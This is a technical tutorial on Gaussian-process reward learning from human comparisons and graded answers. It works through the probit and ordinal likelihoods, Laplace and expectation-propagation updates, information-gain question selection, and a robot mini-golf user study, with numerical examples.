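# Gaussian-process reward learning from graded answers

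## Gaussian-process reward models and graded answers

Gaussian-process reward learning estimates what a person values from their answers to questions about items, such as the movements of a robot, the gaits of a walking machine or pieces of text. A statistical model uses these answers to estimate the utility *f*(*x*), a hidden number that measures how much the person values item *x*. Robotics papers call this number the reward, and the function that assigns it to each item the reward function. The model is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, so it gives an estimate of *f* and its uncertainty at every item. Most systems of this kind ask only which of two items is better. A graded answer also gives a degree, which can be how good an item is, how much better one item is than another, or how sure the person is of their choice.

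### Why learn a reward from judgements

A robot that plans its own movements needs a function that ranks the possible movements. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, consider it impractical for a programmer to write this function for the full range of situations that a robot meets. For a self-driving car, the programmer would have to decide how much speed to give up for a metre of clearance, and then check that the same trade-off gives sensible driving on an icy road or behind a cyclist.

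Human demonstrations and numerical scores also have problems. A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand, and even a good demonstration may be the wrong target. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. People also struggle to score movements consistently, and find it much easier to say which of two movements is better.

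A comparison between two options gives at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. Twenty gaits have 20! possible orders, and log₂(20!) is about 61.1, so sorting them from worst to best with no other knowledge takes at least 62 error-free comparisons in the worst case. For each comparison, someone has to watch two movements through to the end. Sometimes watching is not enough. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) discusses a lower-body exoskeleton, a powered frame that walks with the wearer's legs inside it. The wearer has to walk in each gait to judge it, and a bad gait feels uncomfortable or unsafe.

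There are three obvious ways to learn from fewer answers. The model can generalise from a few judged items to many others, which is what the GP does. The system can choose its questions well (active querying) instead of drawing them at random. Or each answer can carry more information, which is the purpose of grades. Researchers are still studying how best to choose questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aimed their comparisons at the task features that a person's earlier teaching had left unclear. In simulations with few questions, their method beat a standard active learner by up to 30.8%.

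### A prior over utilities

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) shows most of what a GP does with a small example. Alice, a simulated person, has preferences over the temperature of her home, between 10 and 25 °C. Her utility curve has three peaks because she exercises, works and relaxes there. The learner has to recover the curve from her answers alone.

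Before the first answer, the learner has only a prior. Under a GP prior, the utilities at any finite set of temperatures follow a joint Gaussian distribution, usually with mean zero. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the utilities of two items. The squared exponential kernel is a common choice:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_k^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{2\ell_i^2}\right)$$

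Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th feature of an item, $\sigma_k^2$ is the prior variance of the utility, and the lengthscale $\ell_i$ sets how far apart two items must be in feature *i* before their utilities become unrelated. Benavoli and Azzimonti set the variance to 1 and the lengthscale to 1.5 degrees. The utility of 20 °C then has a correlation of 0.80 with the utility of 21 °C, 0.14 with that of 23 °C, and practically zero with that of 25 °C. The prior's only assumption about the shape of the curve is that similar items have similar utilities.

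Suppose for a moment that Alice could read her utility at 20 °C off a dial, without error. The standard deviation of *f*, which was 1 everywhere, drops to 0 at 20 °C and to 0.60 at 21 °C, but only to 0.99 at 23 °C. That is the picture to keep in mind: the posterior, the distribution over utilities after the answers so far, is narrow near the judged items and wide elsewhere. For several such readings **y** with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior is again a GP, and its mean and variance at a new item $x_*$ have a closed form:

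$$\mu(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$$

The matrix *K* holds the kernel values among the judged items, and the vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ holds those between the judged items and the new one.

Alice has no dial, so she answers comparisons instead. After 19 comparisons, the 95% band around the estimated curve was still wide, and the posterior was still inconclusive about whether she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C, which had not appeared in any of the pairs. After 40, the posterior probability that she prefers 20 °C was close to 1, although she had still not been asked to compare those two temperatures. Alice never makes a mistake in this example, so a real person would need to answer more questions.

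A simpler, linear model would have failed here however many questions it used. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so along a single feature such as temperature the reward can only rise or fall. It cannot represent a favourite in the middle, let alone three. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) gives evidence of the same limit. In its simulation of a person and a robot using well-chosen questions, a GP reward model kept improving while a linear one levelled off with more than 10% of preferences still wrong.

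Neural networks are also flexible, but according to Bıyık and colleagues they typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. Active querying also depends on knowing how uncertain the model is, which is hard to estimate for a large network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, try to solve this by tracking uncertainty only within a low-dimensional subspace of the network's parameters. The computing time of the standard GP method grows with the cube of the number of data points, though this hardly matters with a few dozen answers from one person. Another limit is that the robot work generally keeps the number of features small.

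### Answers are not measurements

When Alice says that she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C, she reports neither *f*(20) nor *f*(18). The model therefore needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer for any given utilities. For a comparison, a link function turns the gap between the two utilities, divided by the answer noise, into a probability. For a grade, the probability depends on where the utility lies among thresholds that separate neighbouring grades. Bayes' rule then combines the answers with the prior:

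$$p(f \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(f)\prod_n p(\text{answer}_n \mid f)$$

The product assumes that the answers are independent given *f*. Each type of answer has its own likelihood, so graded answers can be added without changing the prior or the kernel. A person can compare some items and grade others, and both types of answer update the same *f*.

The closed form above then no longer applies. With two items, for example, the prior is a round or oval hill over the plane of possible pairs (*f*(A), *f*(B)). If the person never errs, the answer "A is better" removes every point where *f*(B) is at least *f*(A), and the part of the hill that remains is not Gaussian. Errors in the answers blur the cut, but the result is still not Gaussian. The exact posterior is known in one important case, comparisons with a probit link (the normal distribution function). Benavoli and Azzimonti show that it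 is a skew GP, a lopsided relative of the GP, and one can draw samples from it. Many other likelihoods have no such solution, and most systems replace the posterior with a Gaussian in any case because this makes later calculations much easier. They do this in one of three ways.

The Laplace approximation uses the peak of the posterior, the most probable utilities given the answers, as its mean. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature there, $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$, where *W* is the matrix of negative second derivatives of the log-likelihood. The method is fast, but its mean is inaccurate when the posterior is lopsided, because the peak and the true mean then differ.

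Expectation propagation replaces the likelihood of each answer with a Gaussian factor, then repeatedly adjusts the factors one at a time, taking the others into account. Bıyık and colleagues describe it as more accurate than Laplace but slower in practice, so they chose Laplace.

Variational inference searches a family of Gaussians *q* for the one closest to the true posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In practice, one does this by maximising the evidence lower bound, which is the expected log-likelihood of the answers under *q* minus the divergence of *q* from the prior. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the expected log-likelihood is a sum over answers, so including a new type of answer only requires adding its terms to the sum.

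### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_r$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

An answer that the learner can predict with certainty has entropy 0. Two equally likely answers give 1 bit, and *r* equally likely answers give $\log_2 r$ bits, which is 1.58 for three grades and 2.32 for five. An answer on an *r*-grade scale can provide at most $\log_2 r$ bits of information, and it will provide less if the person hesitates between neighbouring grades.

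The information gain of a question is the expected reduction in uncertainty about *f* from its answer. Computing it directly is awkward, since *f* is a whole function, and the learner would have to update the posterior for every candidate question and every possible reply. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by using the symmetry of information: what the answer reveals about *f* equals what *f* would reveal about the answer. So

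$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_f\big[H(\text{answer}\mid f)\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the current posterior. Both terms now concern a single answer with a handful of possible values, and one posterior serves for all the candidates. The first term is large when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is small when the answer would be nearly certain if *f* were known, which in practice means that the person finds the question easy. A good question has both properties.

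A coin example shows why the second term matters. One bag contains only fair coins. Another contains equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time. A coin drawn at random from either bag has a one-half chance of landing heads, so the first term is 1 bit in both cases. For a fair coin, the entropy of the toss is still 1 bit when the coin's identity is known, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. For a bent coin, knowing which kind it is lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the toss gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about which kind it is.

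The coin represents *f* and the toss represents the answer. Asking a person to choose between two gaits that they are known to value equally is like drawing from the first bag. The learner cannot predict the reply and learns nothing from it. The second bag represents questions on which the plausible utility functions disagree, each with some confidence. A learner that maximised the first term alone could not distinguish these cases, and Houlsby and colleagues point to demonstrations in which such learners keep returning to the noisiest questions.

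Active systems usually apply the formula greedily, asking the question with the highest gain, updating the posterior and repeating. Finding the best set of questions in advance is computationally intractable in general, but Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that the greedy rule can do nearly as well.

### Three kinds of graded answer

An **ordinal label**, or grade, puts one item into one of *r* ordered categories. For example, a hotel guest might call a room "bad", "neutral" or "good". The label places the item's utility, *f*(*x*), between two thresholds, so it gives information about the overall level of utility. Comparisons can't determine that level, because adding ten to every utility leaves every gap the same. Bıyık and colleagues therefore have to fix *f* at zero for one arbitrary item. A wearer who prefers gait A to gait B, for instance, may find both painful. But two rooms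 that are both "good" get the same label however much the guest prefers one of them, so Bıyık combines labels with comparisons.

In a **graded comparison**, a person says which of two items is better and how strongly they prefer it. For example, a shopper might try on two pairs of shoes and say the second is "much more comfortable." The answer gives information about the sign and rough size of the utility difference *f*(A) − *f*(B), but like any comparison, it leaves the overall level of *f* undetermined. Graded comparisons also require the sizes of utility differences to be meaningful. If a person never errs, their binary choices reveal only the order of the utilities, and any order-preserving transformation of those utilities fits the choices equally well. Bıyık works out how to use graded comparisons, collected with a slider, for rewards of a fixed parametric form, and argues that they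 would extend to a GP through the Laplace approximation.

The third kind is a **binary choice with a confidence rating**. An optician asks whether the letters are sharper with lens one or lens two, and the patient says "two, but I'm not sure". The rating indicates how reliable the choice is, but how to model it is less obvious than in the other two cases. A low rating could raise the answer noise, so that the learner gives that choice less weight. Wu and colleagues instead treat the rating as a measurement of the absolute gap |*f*(A) − *f*(B)|, reasoning that people are surer when the two options are further apart. This is often reasonable, but not always. Almost anyone would be completely sure they prefer £11 to £10, even though the gap is small.

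Wu and colleagues warn that asking for ratings adds to the person's mental load and may lengthen each trial. They suggest perhaps collecting ratings only early on, when the model is most uncertain.

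## Active learning from binary comparisons: a robot playing mini-golf

Graded answers extend a method that uses only binary comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues combined a GP reward model with active querying and tested it with people teaching a robot to play mini-golf. The robot shows the person two complete movements, called trajectories, and the person picks the better one. The system then updates its model and chooses the next two to show. The 2023 journal version adds another simulation and a variant that looks only for the best trajectory.

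### The likelihood of a choice

The likelihood of a comparison uses the probit link:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the normal distribution function. The formula comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005). *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* starts with a person who always picks the item with the higher utility, then adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each utility. The difference between the two errors has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the formula divides by √2σ. This divisor is the answer noise $c_p$.

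If √2σ = 1, the person picks the better item 84% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% when it is 2. When the gap is 0, they pick each item half the time. Only the ratio of the gap to the noise matters, so doubling both σ and every utility changes none of these probabilities. Houlsby and colleagues therefore set √2σ to 1, which measures utility in units of the person's own error. The formula also applies the same σ to every pair, so it doesn't fit a person who judges speed reliably and clearance badly.

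### From choices to a posterior

The Laplace approximation that Bıyık and colleagues use starts from the peak of the posterior. For a zero-mean prior with kernel matrix *K*, finding the peak means minimising

$$S(\mathbf f) = -\sum_n \ln\Phi(z_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf f^\top K^{-1}\mathbf f, \qquad z_n = \frac{f(\text{chosen}_n)-f(\text{rejected}_n)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}$$

The sum penalises utilities that contradict the answers, and the other term penalises those that are improbable under the prior. Chu and Ghahramani prove that *S* is convex, so a standard optimiser cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

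The other ingredient is *W*, the matrix of negative second derivatives in the posterior covariance $(K^{-1}+W)^{-1}$. Let φ be the normal density and let ρ = φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*). One comparison between A and B adds the following block to *W*:

$$\frac{\rho^2 + z\rho}{2\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

For example, two golf shots A and B might differ so much that their utilities are independent under the prior, each with variance 1. If √2σ = 1 and the person prefers A, the peak moves from (0, 0) to *f*(A) = 0.38 and *f*(B) = −0.38, and the factor in front of the matrix is 0.44. The variance of the gap *f*(A) − *f*(B) falls from 2 to 1.06, while the variance of the average of the two utilities stays at 0.5.

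This case is simple enough to solve exactly, and the exact posterior has a mean gap of 0.92 with variance 1.15. The Laplace approximation puts the gap at 0.77, so it updates a little too little on the answer, and it also slightly underestimates the variance.

To predict the utilities of two new items, the system needs the kernel values $\mathbf k_*$ between them and the items already judged, and the 2 × 2 kernel matrix $K_0$ of the new items themselves. Their posterior mean and covariance are

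$$\boldsymbol\mu_* = \mathbf k_* K^{-1}\hat{\mathbf f}, \qquad \Sigma_* = K_0 - \mathbf k_*(I+WK)^{-1}W\mathbf k_*^\top$$

where $\hat{\mathbf f}$ is the peak. The covariance matters because nearby items share their uncertainty. The learner may know very little about the level of two similar shots and still be fairly sure that they are about equally good.

### The missing constant

The average did not move in the example because the likelihood depends only on the gap. Any information about the overall level of *f* has to come from the prior, however many comparisons the person makes.

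Bıyık and colleagues build their fixed zero, $f(\bar x)=0$ at an arbitrary reference item $\bar x$, into the kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\theta\|x-x'\|^2\right) - \exp\left(-\theta\|x-\bar x\|^2-\theta\|x'-\bar x\|^2\right)$$

The first term is the squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and the same lengthscale for every feature. If one of the two items is the reference item, the terms cancel, so $f(\bar x)$ has zero variance and zero covariance with the utility of any other item. Far from the reference item, the second term vanishes, leaving only the first. The result is the same as if the person had reported, without noise, a utility of zero for $\bar x$ before the first question.

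The paper argues that this adds no assumption, because one can make any utility function zero at $\bar x$ by subtracting a constant, which changes no preferences. This is true of the functions, but anchoring slightly changes the prior over them. Under the anchored kernel, the difference in utility between the reference item and a distant item has variance 1, whereas the difference between two other items that are far from it and from each other has variance 2. The reference item is therefore less likely to be extreme under this prior than it would be without anchoring. This probably matters little after a few answers.

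Houlsby and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by learning the gaps directly. If *f* has a GP prior, so does the gap, and the covariance between the gaps of two pairs is

$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((A,B),(C,D)\big) = k(A,C)+k(B,D)-k(A,D)-k(B,C)$$

Any constant added to *f* cancels in a comparison, and preference learning becomes ordinary GP classification on pairs. Bıyık and colleagues object that this doubles the number of input dimensions and produces a model that predicts the outcomes of comparisons, but a robot planning a movement needs a reward for each trajectory.

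### Choosing the next pair

Chu and Ghahramani suggested choosing each comparison by its expected information gain but left this to future work. Houlsby and colleagues worked out how to do it for GP classification and preference learning, and the robot system takes its criterion from them.

For a comparison, both entropies in the information gain depend only on the gap. Under the approximate posterior, the gap is Gaussian with mean Δ = μ(A) − μ(B) and variance

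$$s^2 = \operatorname{Var} f(A) + \operatorname{Var} f(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(A),f(B)\big)$$

Averaging the likelihood over this Gaussian gives the probability that the person will pick A, which is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2\sigma^2+s^2})$. If *h*(*p*) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, the score is

$$\text{score}(A,B) = h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)\right) - m$$

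where *m* is the average of $h(\Phi(g/\sqrt2\sigma))$ over the possible gaps *g*. That average has no exact formula. Houlsby and colleagues noticed that *h*(Φ(*t*)) is almost the same curve as $\exp(-t^2/(\pi\ln 2))$, with an error that never reaches 0.003. Averaging this bell curve over a Gaussian is easy:

$$m \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2\,\sigma^2}{\pi\ln 2\,\sigma^2+s^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2(\pi\ln 2\,\sigma^2+s^2)}\right)$$

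So the system can score a pair without drawing any samples from the GP.

Bıyık and colleagues print a slightly different expression, and the journal version repeats it:

$$m_{\text{printed}} = \sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln 2\,\sigma^2}{\pi\ln 2\,\sigma^2+2s^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{\pi\ln 2\,\sigma^2+2s^2}\right)$$

This would be right if the noise in the gap had variance σ², but the likelihood gives it variance 2σ². The appendix appears to omit the factor √2σ when it introduces the bell curve. For example, if √2σ = 1 and the learner already knows that a gap is exactly 1, it has nothing left to learn from that pair, but the printed formula still gives the pair a score of 0.23 bits. If the experiments used this formula, the active learner did well despite a distorted score.

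The table applies the corrected formula to several pairs of golf shots, again with √2σ = 1. All entropies are in bits.

| Pair | Δ | *s*² | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy if *f* were known | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same shot twice | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two shots that are almost certainly equally good | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A clearly good shot and a clearly bad one | 3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
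| Two very different shots, before any answer | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| The same two shots, after the person has preferred one | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The two equally good shots are like the bag of fair coins, and the learner can already predict the answer for the good shot and the bad one. The fourth pair scores highest because the learner doesn't know which shot is better, while the person probably sees a clear difference. Asking the same question again still has some value, because the person may have made a mistake.

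When the two items are identical, Δ and *s*² are both zero. The answer then has an entropy of 1 bit, *m* is also 1, and the score is zero, the lowest possible information gain. Bıyık and colleagues prove this as a remark because volume removal, an older family of methods, had trouble with this case. Those methods select the question whose answer will rule out the most candidate reward functions, and the selected question can be a comparison of a trajectory with itself.

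The Laplace approximation may be a more serious weakness than the bell curve. On a cancer classification dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the information given by the chosen question with that given by the best question available. The chosen question gave about 7% less with expectation propagation and about 40% less with Laplace, while the bell curve on its own reduced the information by only 0.16%. This was a single dataset and did not involve preferences, so the figures may not carry over to robots. But none of the robot experiments used expectation propagation, which might have made the active learner even better.

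### Simulated people

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in two environments. In *Driver*, another car cuts in front, and the features of a trajectory are the distance to that car, the speed, the heading and the distance to the nearest lane centre. In *Tosser*, a robot hits a falling capsule towards some baskets, and the features are how far the capsule travels and how often it flips. The simulated person had a linear or quadratic reward function with random coefficients, and answered with Gaussian noise. Each learner could ask up to 200 questions, and the authors repeated each experiment with five reward functions.

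The experiments compared ActiveGP, the method described here, with two other learners. RandomGP uses the same model but picks its pairs at random, and ActiveLinear chooses informative questions for a linear reward model. When the true reward was quadratic, ActiveGP predicted the person's preferences better than ActiveLinear, whose results varied widely depending on how well a linear model fit the reward. When the true reward was linear, ActiveLinear learned faster, but ActiveGP caught up. ActiveGP also learned much faster than RandomGP in both environments.

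The journal version adds *Swimmer*, a three-link robot swimming in a plane. Bıyık and colleagues averaged ten raw measurements over time, such as joint angles and velocities, and used these averages instead of hand-designed features. When the true reward was linear, ActiveGP remained behind ActiveLinear after 200 questions, though it was still improving. They attribute this to the use of ten features. A GP has to learn the shape of the reward in every direction, whereas a linear model needs just one weight per feature.

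The advantage of active over random questions depends on which trajectories are used to test the learners. Random controls mostly produce dull trajectories, in which the car shuffles back and forth or the robot misses the capsule. The authors therefore tested on a small set of trajectories that were reasonably different from one another. They acknowledge that with a much larger test set, random questions could look as good as active ones or even better, because dull trajectories would dominate both the questions and the test. Their choice seems fair for a robot that must behave well in unusual situations, but the benefit would be smaller for someone who cared mostly about typical trajectories.

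### Ten people and eight targets

The study with real people used a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. The robot hit a golf ball towards eight targets and could vary only the speed and angle of the shot. Each participant began by giving the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and had to learn a reward over speed and angle from comparisons between shots.

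Ten people aged 19 to 28 took part, six men and four women. Each answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order: 15 chosen by ActiveGP, 15 by ActiveLinear, 15 at random for RandomGP, and 5 random ones held out for testing. The robot then played the shot with the highest value under each of the three learned rewards, again in shuffled order, and the participant scored each shot from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good).

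| Method | Accuracy on the test comparisons | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveGP | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| RandomGP | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| ActiveLinear | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The figures are means with standard errors, and ActiveGP's lead over each of the others was statistically significant (p < 0.05) on both measures. The accuracy result rests on only 50 test comparisons, 5 for each of 10 people, so 0.74 means 37 correct predictions and 0.62 means 31. The ratings are more convincing because the differences are large and the ratings measure what a player wants from the robot.

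The linear model was at a disadvantage in this game because, as with Alice's temperatures, it can't represent a favourite in the middle. The shot it rates highest is always at the edge of what the robot can do, for example as fast and as far to the left as possible. ActiveLinear still sometimes got high ratings when a person's favourite target was near the edge. A linear model could have worked with other features, such as the distance from the ball to each target, but then someone would have had to tell the robot where the targets were. The study therefore shows what a GP can do with two simple features, but not that linear rewards fail when a designer chooses the features well.

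The model also seems to have mattered more here than the choice of questions. With active questions, replacing the linear model with a GP raised the rating by 3.5 points. With a GP, replacing random questions with active ones raised it by 1.8 points.

### Learning the whole reward or finding the best item

RandomGP and ActiveLinear predicted comparisons equally well in the mini-golf study, but people rated the final shots very differently. Bıyık and colleagues distinguish reward learning, which is predicting preferences between arbitrary items, from reward optimisation, which is finding the best item. A car that will face many different situations needs reward learning. An exoskeleton wearer who wants a comfortable gait needs only reward optimisation, because it doesn't matter to them which of two bad gaits is worse.

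The information gain above is about the whole of *f*, so ActiveGP uses some of its questions to compare items that are almost certainly bad. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) make a similar criticism of the criterion in general. The criterion does not account for which inputs the model will later encounter, so it can favour data of limited relevance. They propose measuring the information gained about future predictions instead.

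For reward optimisation, the natural fix would be to maximise the information about which item is best. In practice this takes too much computation, because for each item that might be the best, the system would have to draw reward functions from the posterior and throw away all those with a different maximum. Bıyık and colleagues instead use a shortcut they call SemiActiveGP. Every question includes the item that currently has the highest posterior mean, and the system chooses the other item by the usual score.

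They tested this in all three simulated environments, with 50 runs in each and reward functions drawn from the GP prior. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the one the learner judged best. They also included ThompsonGP, a method from earlier exoskeleton work, which draws one reward function from the posterior and pairs the best item under that function with the item preferred in the previous question.

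In *Tosser*, which has two features, all the methods except RandomGP did about equally well. In *Driver*, SemiActiveGP had the lowest regret at first, but ActiveGP overtook it after many questions. The authors suggest that SemiActiveGP may occasionally rule out a region that contains the true best trajectory and never return to it. In *Swimmer*, SemiActiveGP stayed ahead for all 200 questions. ThompsonGP fell behind in *Driver* and eventually in *Swimmer*, possibly because it tends to compare two items of similar value, which makes the answers noisy. SemiActiveGP and ThompsonGP were both poor at reward learning, as expected.

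ActiveGP takes far longer to choose a question than the other two methods. The system chose from 1,000 trajectories prepared in advance, which form 499,500 possible pairs. ActiveGP scores every pair and took about 83 seconds per question on average. SemiActiveGP already has one item of the pair, so it scores only the possible challengers and took 0.12 seconds. ThompsonGP took less than a hundredth of a second. For 200 questions, ActiveGP would spend more than four and a half hours computing, which is hard to ask of a person waiting for each pair, especially one wearing an exoskeleton. Scoring only a random sample of the pairs would be faster but could miss the best one.

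### At most one bit per answer

A comparison can provide at most 1 bit of information, however well the question is chosen, and noisy answers provide much less. With the noise in the examples above, the first question provides only 0.41 bits. Bıyık and colleagues expect the gain per question to fall as the model learns, because fewer pairs remain unpredictable.

In the mini-golf study, each method received 15 binary answers, which could supply at most 15 bits. Learning a complete ranking of eight targets from scratch takes about 15.3 bits, because there are 8! = 40,320 possible rankings. Even a robot that knew where all the targets were, with a player who never made a mistake, could not have been certain of recovering the full ranking, and the real robot also had to discover the targets. It didn't need the full ranking to play a good shot, but each answer showed only which shot was better,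 not by how much. A participant comparing a shot at their 9-point target with one at their 2-point target gave the same answer as one comparing a 9 with an 8.

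## Ordered labels in a Gaussian process: the threshold model of 2005

Unlike a comparison, a grade gives information about the overall level of utility. Chu and Ghahramani built their model of comparisons on techniques they had first developed for grades in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (2005). There, they put a GP prior over the utilities, as in the mini-golf study, but use a different likelihood for the answers.

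### The probability of a grade

The model assumes that a person judging item *x* forms an impression of its utility, *f*(*x*) plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation *c*. The thresholds $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_{r-1}$ cut the utility scale into *r* intervals, and the person reports the interval that contains their impression. The probability of grade *j* is therefore

$$P(y=j \mid f) = \Phi\left(\frac{b_j-f}{c}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{b_{j-1}-f}{c}\right)$$

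with $b_0=-\infty$ and $b_r=+\infty$, so the lowest and highest grades have no outer limit. Here *c* is the answer noise $c_o$.

For example, suppose there are four grades with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An item with utility 0.5 is in the middle of grade 3, so the person gives it grade 3 with probability 68%, and grades 2 and 4 with probability 16% each. An item with utility 0.9 is close to the upper threshold, so the probability of grade 3 falls to 54% and the probability of grade 4 rises to 42%.

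With *r* = 2 there is one threshold, and the probability of the higher grade is

$$P(y=2\mid f) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{b_1-f}{c}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{f-b_1}{c}\right)$$

This is the ordinary probit classifier, which sorts items into two classes. A comparison has the same form, with the gap *f*(A) − *f*(B) in place of *f* and a threshold of zero. A grade contains the person's error on only one item, so $c_o=\sigma$, whereas a comparison contains their errors on two, so $c_p=\sqrt2\,\sigma$.

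### Derivatives for the Laplace approximation

To find the peak of the posterior and the curvature there, the Laplace approximation needs two derivatives of the log-likelihood. Write $z_1=(b_j-f)/c$ and $z_2=(b_{j-1}-f)/c$ for the scaled distances to the upper and lower thresholds of the reported grade, and $P=\Phi(z_1)-\Phi(z_2)$ for its probability. The slope is

$$\frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial f} = \frac{\varphi(z_2)-\varphi(z_1)}{c\,P}$$

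and the negative second derivative, which is the item's entry in the matrix *W*, is

$$W = \frac{1}{c^2}\left[\left(\frac{\varphi(z_2)-\varphi(z_1)}{P}\right)^2 + \frac{z_1\varphi(z_1)-z_2\varphi(z_2)}{P}\right]$$

At an infinite threshold, both φ(*z*) and *z*φ(*z*) are zero. The slope is positive when *f* is below the middle of the reported interval, negative when *f* is above it, and zero in the middle, so it pushes *f* towards the interval.

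*W* always lies between 0 and 1/*c*². It approaches the upper limit, which is the precision of a direct reading of *f* with noise *c*, as the grade's interval becomes very narrow. In the middle of a very wide grade, *W* is close to zero because a small change in *f* would hardly affect the answer. Since *W* is never negative, the posterior has a single peak, as it does with comparisons.

A grade concerns one item, so it adds one number to the diagonal of *W*, where a comparison adds a 2 × 2 block.

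### The same term in expectation propagation

To update the Gaussian factor for one answer, expectation propagation first removes that factor from the current posterior, which leaves a Gaussian for the item's utility with mean *m* and variance *v*. It then multiplies this Gaussian by the true likelihood of the grade and computes the mean and variance of the product. It chooses a new factor that gives the same mean and variance when multiplied by the Gaussian, then moves to the next answer.

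The threshold likelihood makes the middle step easy. The person's impression is the sum of two independent Gaussian quantities, the utility and the error, so its variance is $s^2=v+c^2$. Let

$$\tilde z_1=\frac{b_j-m}{s},\qquad \tilde z_2=\frac{b_{j-1}-m}{s},\qquad Z=\Phi(\tilde z_1)-\Phi(\tilde z_2)$$

*Z* is the probability of the grade before the person gives it. The new mean and variance are

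$$m' = m+\frac{v}{s}\,g,\qquad v' = v-\frac{v^2}{s^2}\,(g^2+h)$$

$$g=\frac{\varphi(\tilde z_2)-\varphi(\tilde z_1)}{Z},\qquad h=\frac{\tilde z_1\varphi(\tilde z_1)-\tilde z_2\varphi(\tilde z_2)}{Z}$$

These are the Laplace derivatives with *m* in place of *f* and *s* in place of *c*. The Laplace approximation evaluates them at a single value of *f*, whereas expectation propagation averages over the plausible values.

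### One update by hand

With a single item and a single answer, these formulas give the exact posterior mean and variance. For example, if the prior is *f* ~ N(0, 1), the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5, then *m* = 0, *v* = 1, *s*² = 1.25 and *s* ≈ 1.118.

Suppose the person gives grade 3, which runs from 0 to 1:

- The scaled thresholds are $\tilde z_2=0$ and $\tilde z_1=1/1.118=0.894$.
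- The normal density is 0.3989 at 0 and 0.2674 at 0.894, and *Z* = 0.8145 − 0.5 = 0.3145.
- This gives *g* = (0.3989 − 0.2674)/0.3145 = 0.418 and *h* = 0.894 × 0.2674/0.3145 = 0.761.
- The new mean is 0.418/1.118 = 0.37.
- The new variance is 1 − (0.175 + 0.761)/1.25 = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.50.

For grade 4, which covers all values above 1, $\tilde z_2$ is 0.894 and $\tilde z_1$ is infinite. *Z* is 1 − 0.8145 = 0.1855, *g* is 0.2674/0.1855 = 1.441, and *h* is −0.894 × 1.441 = −1.289. The mean is 1.441/1.118 = 1.29 and the variance is 1 − (2.077 − 1.289)/1.25 = 0.37, so the standard deviation is 0.61.

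A person who could say only "above 0" or "below 0" would give less information. For "above 0", *g* is 0.3989/0.5 = 0.798 and *h* is 0. The mean is then 0.71 and the variance is 1 − 0.637/1.25 = 0.49, which gives a standard deviation of 0.70.

| Answer | Exact mean | Exact standard deviation | Laplace mean | Laplace standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
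| Grade 4 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| Above 0 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

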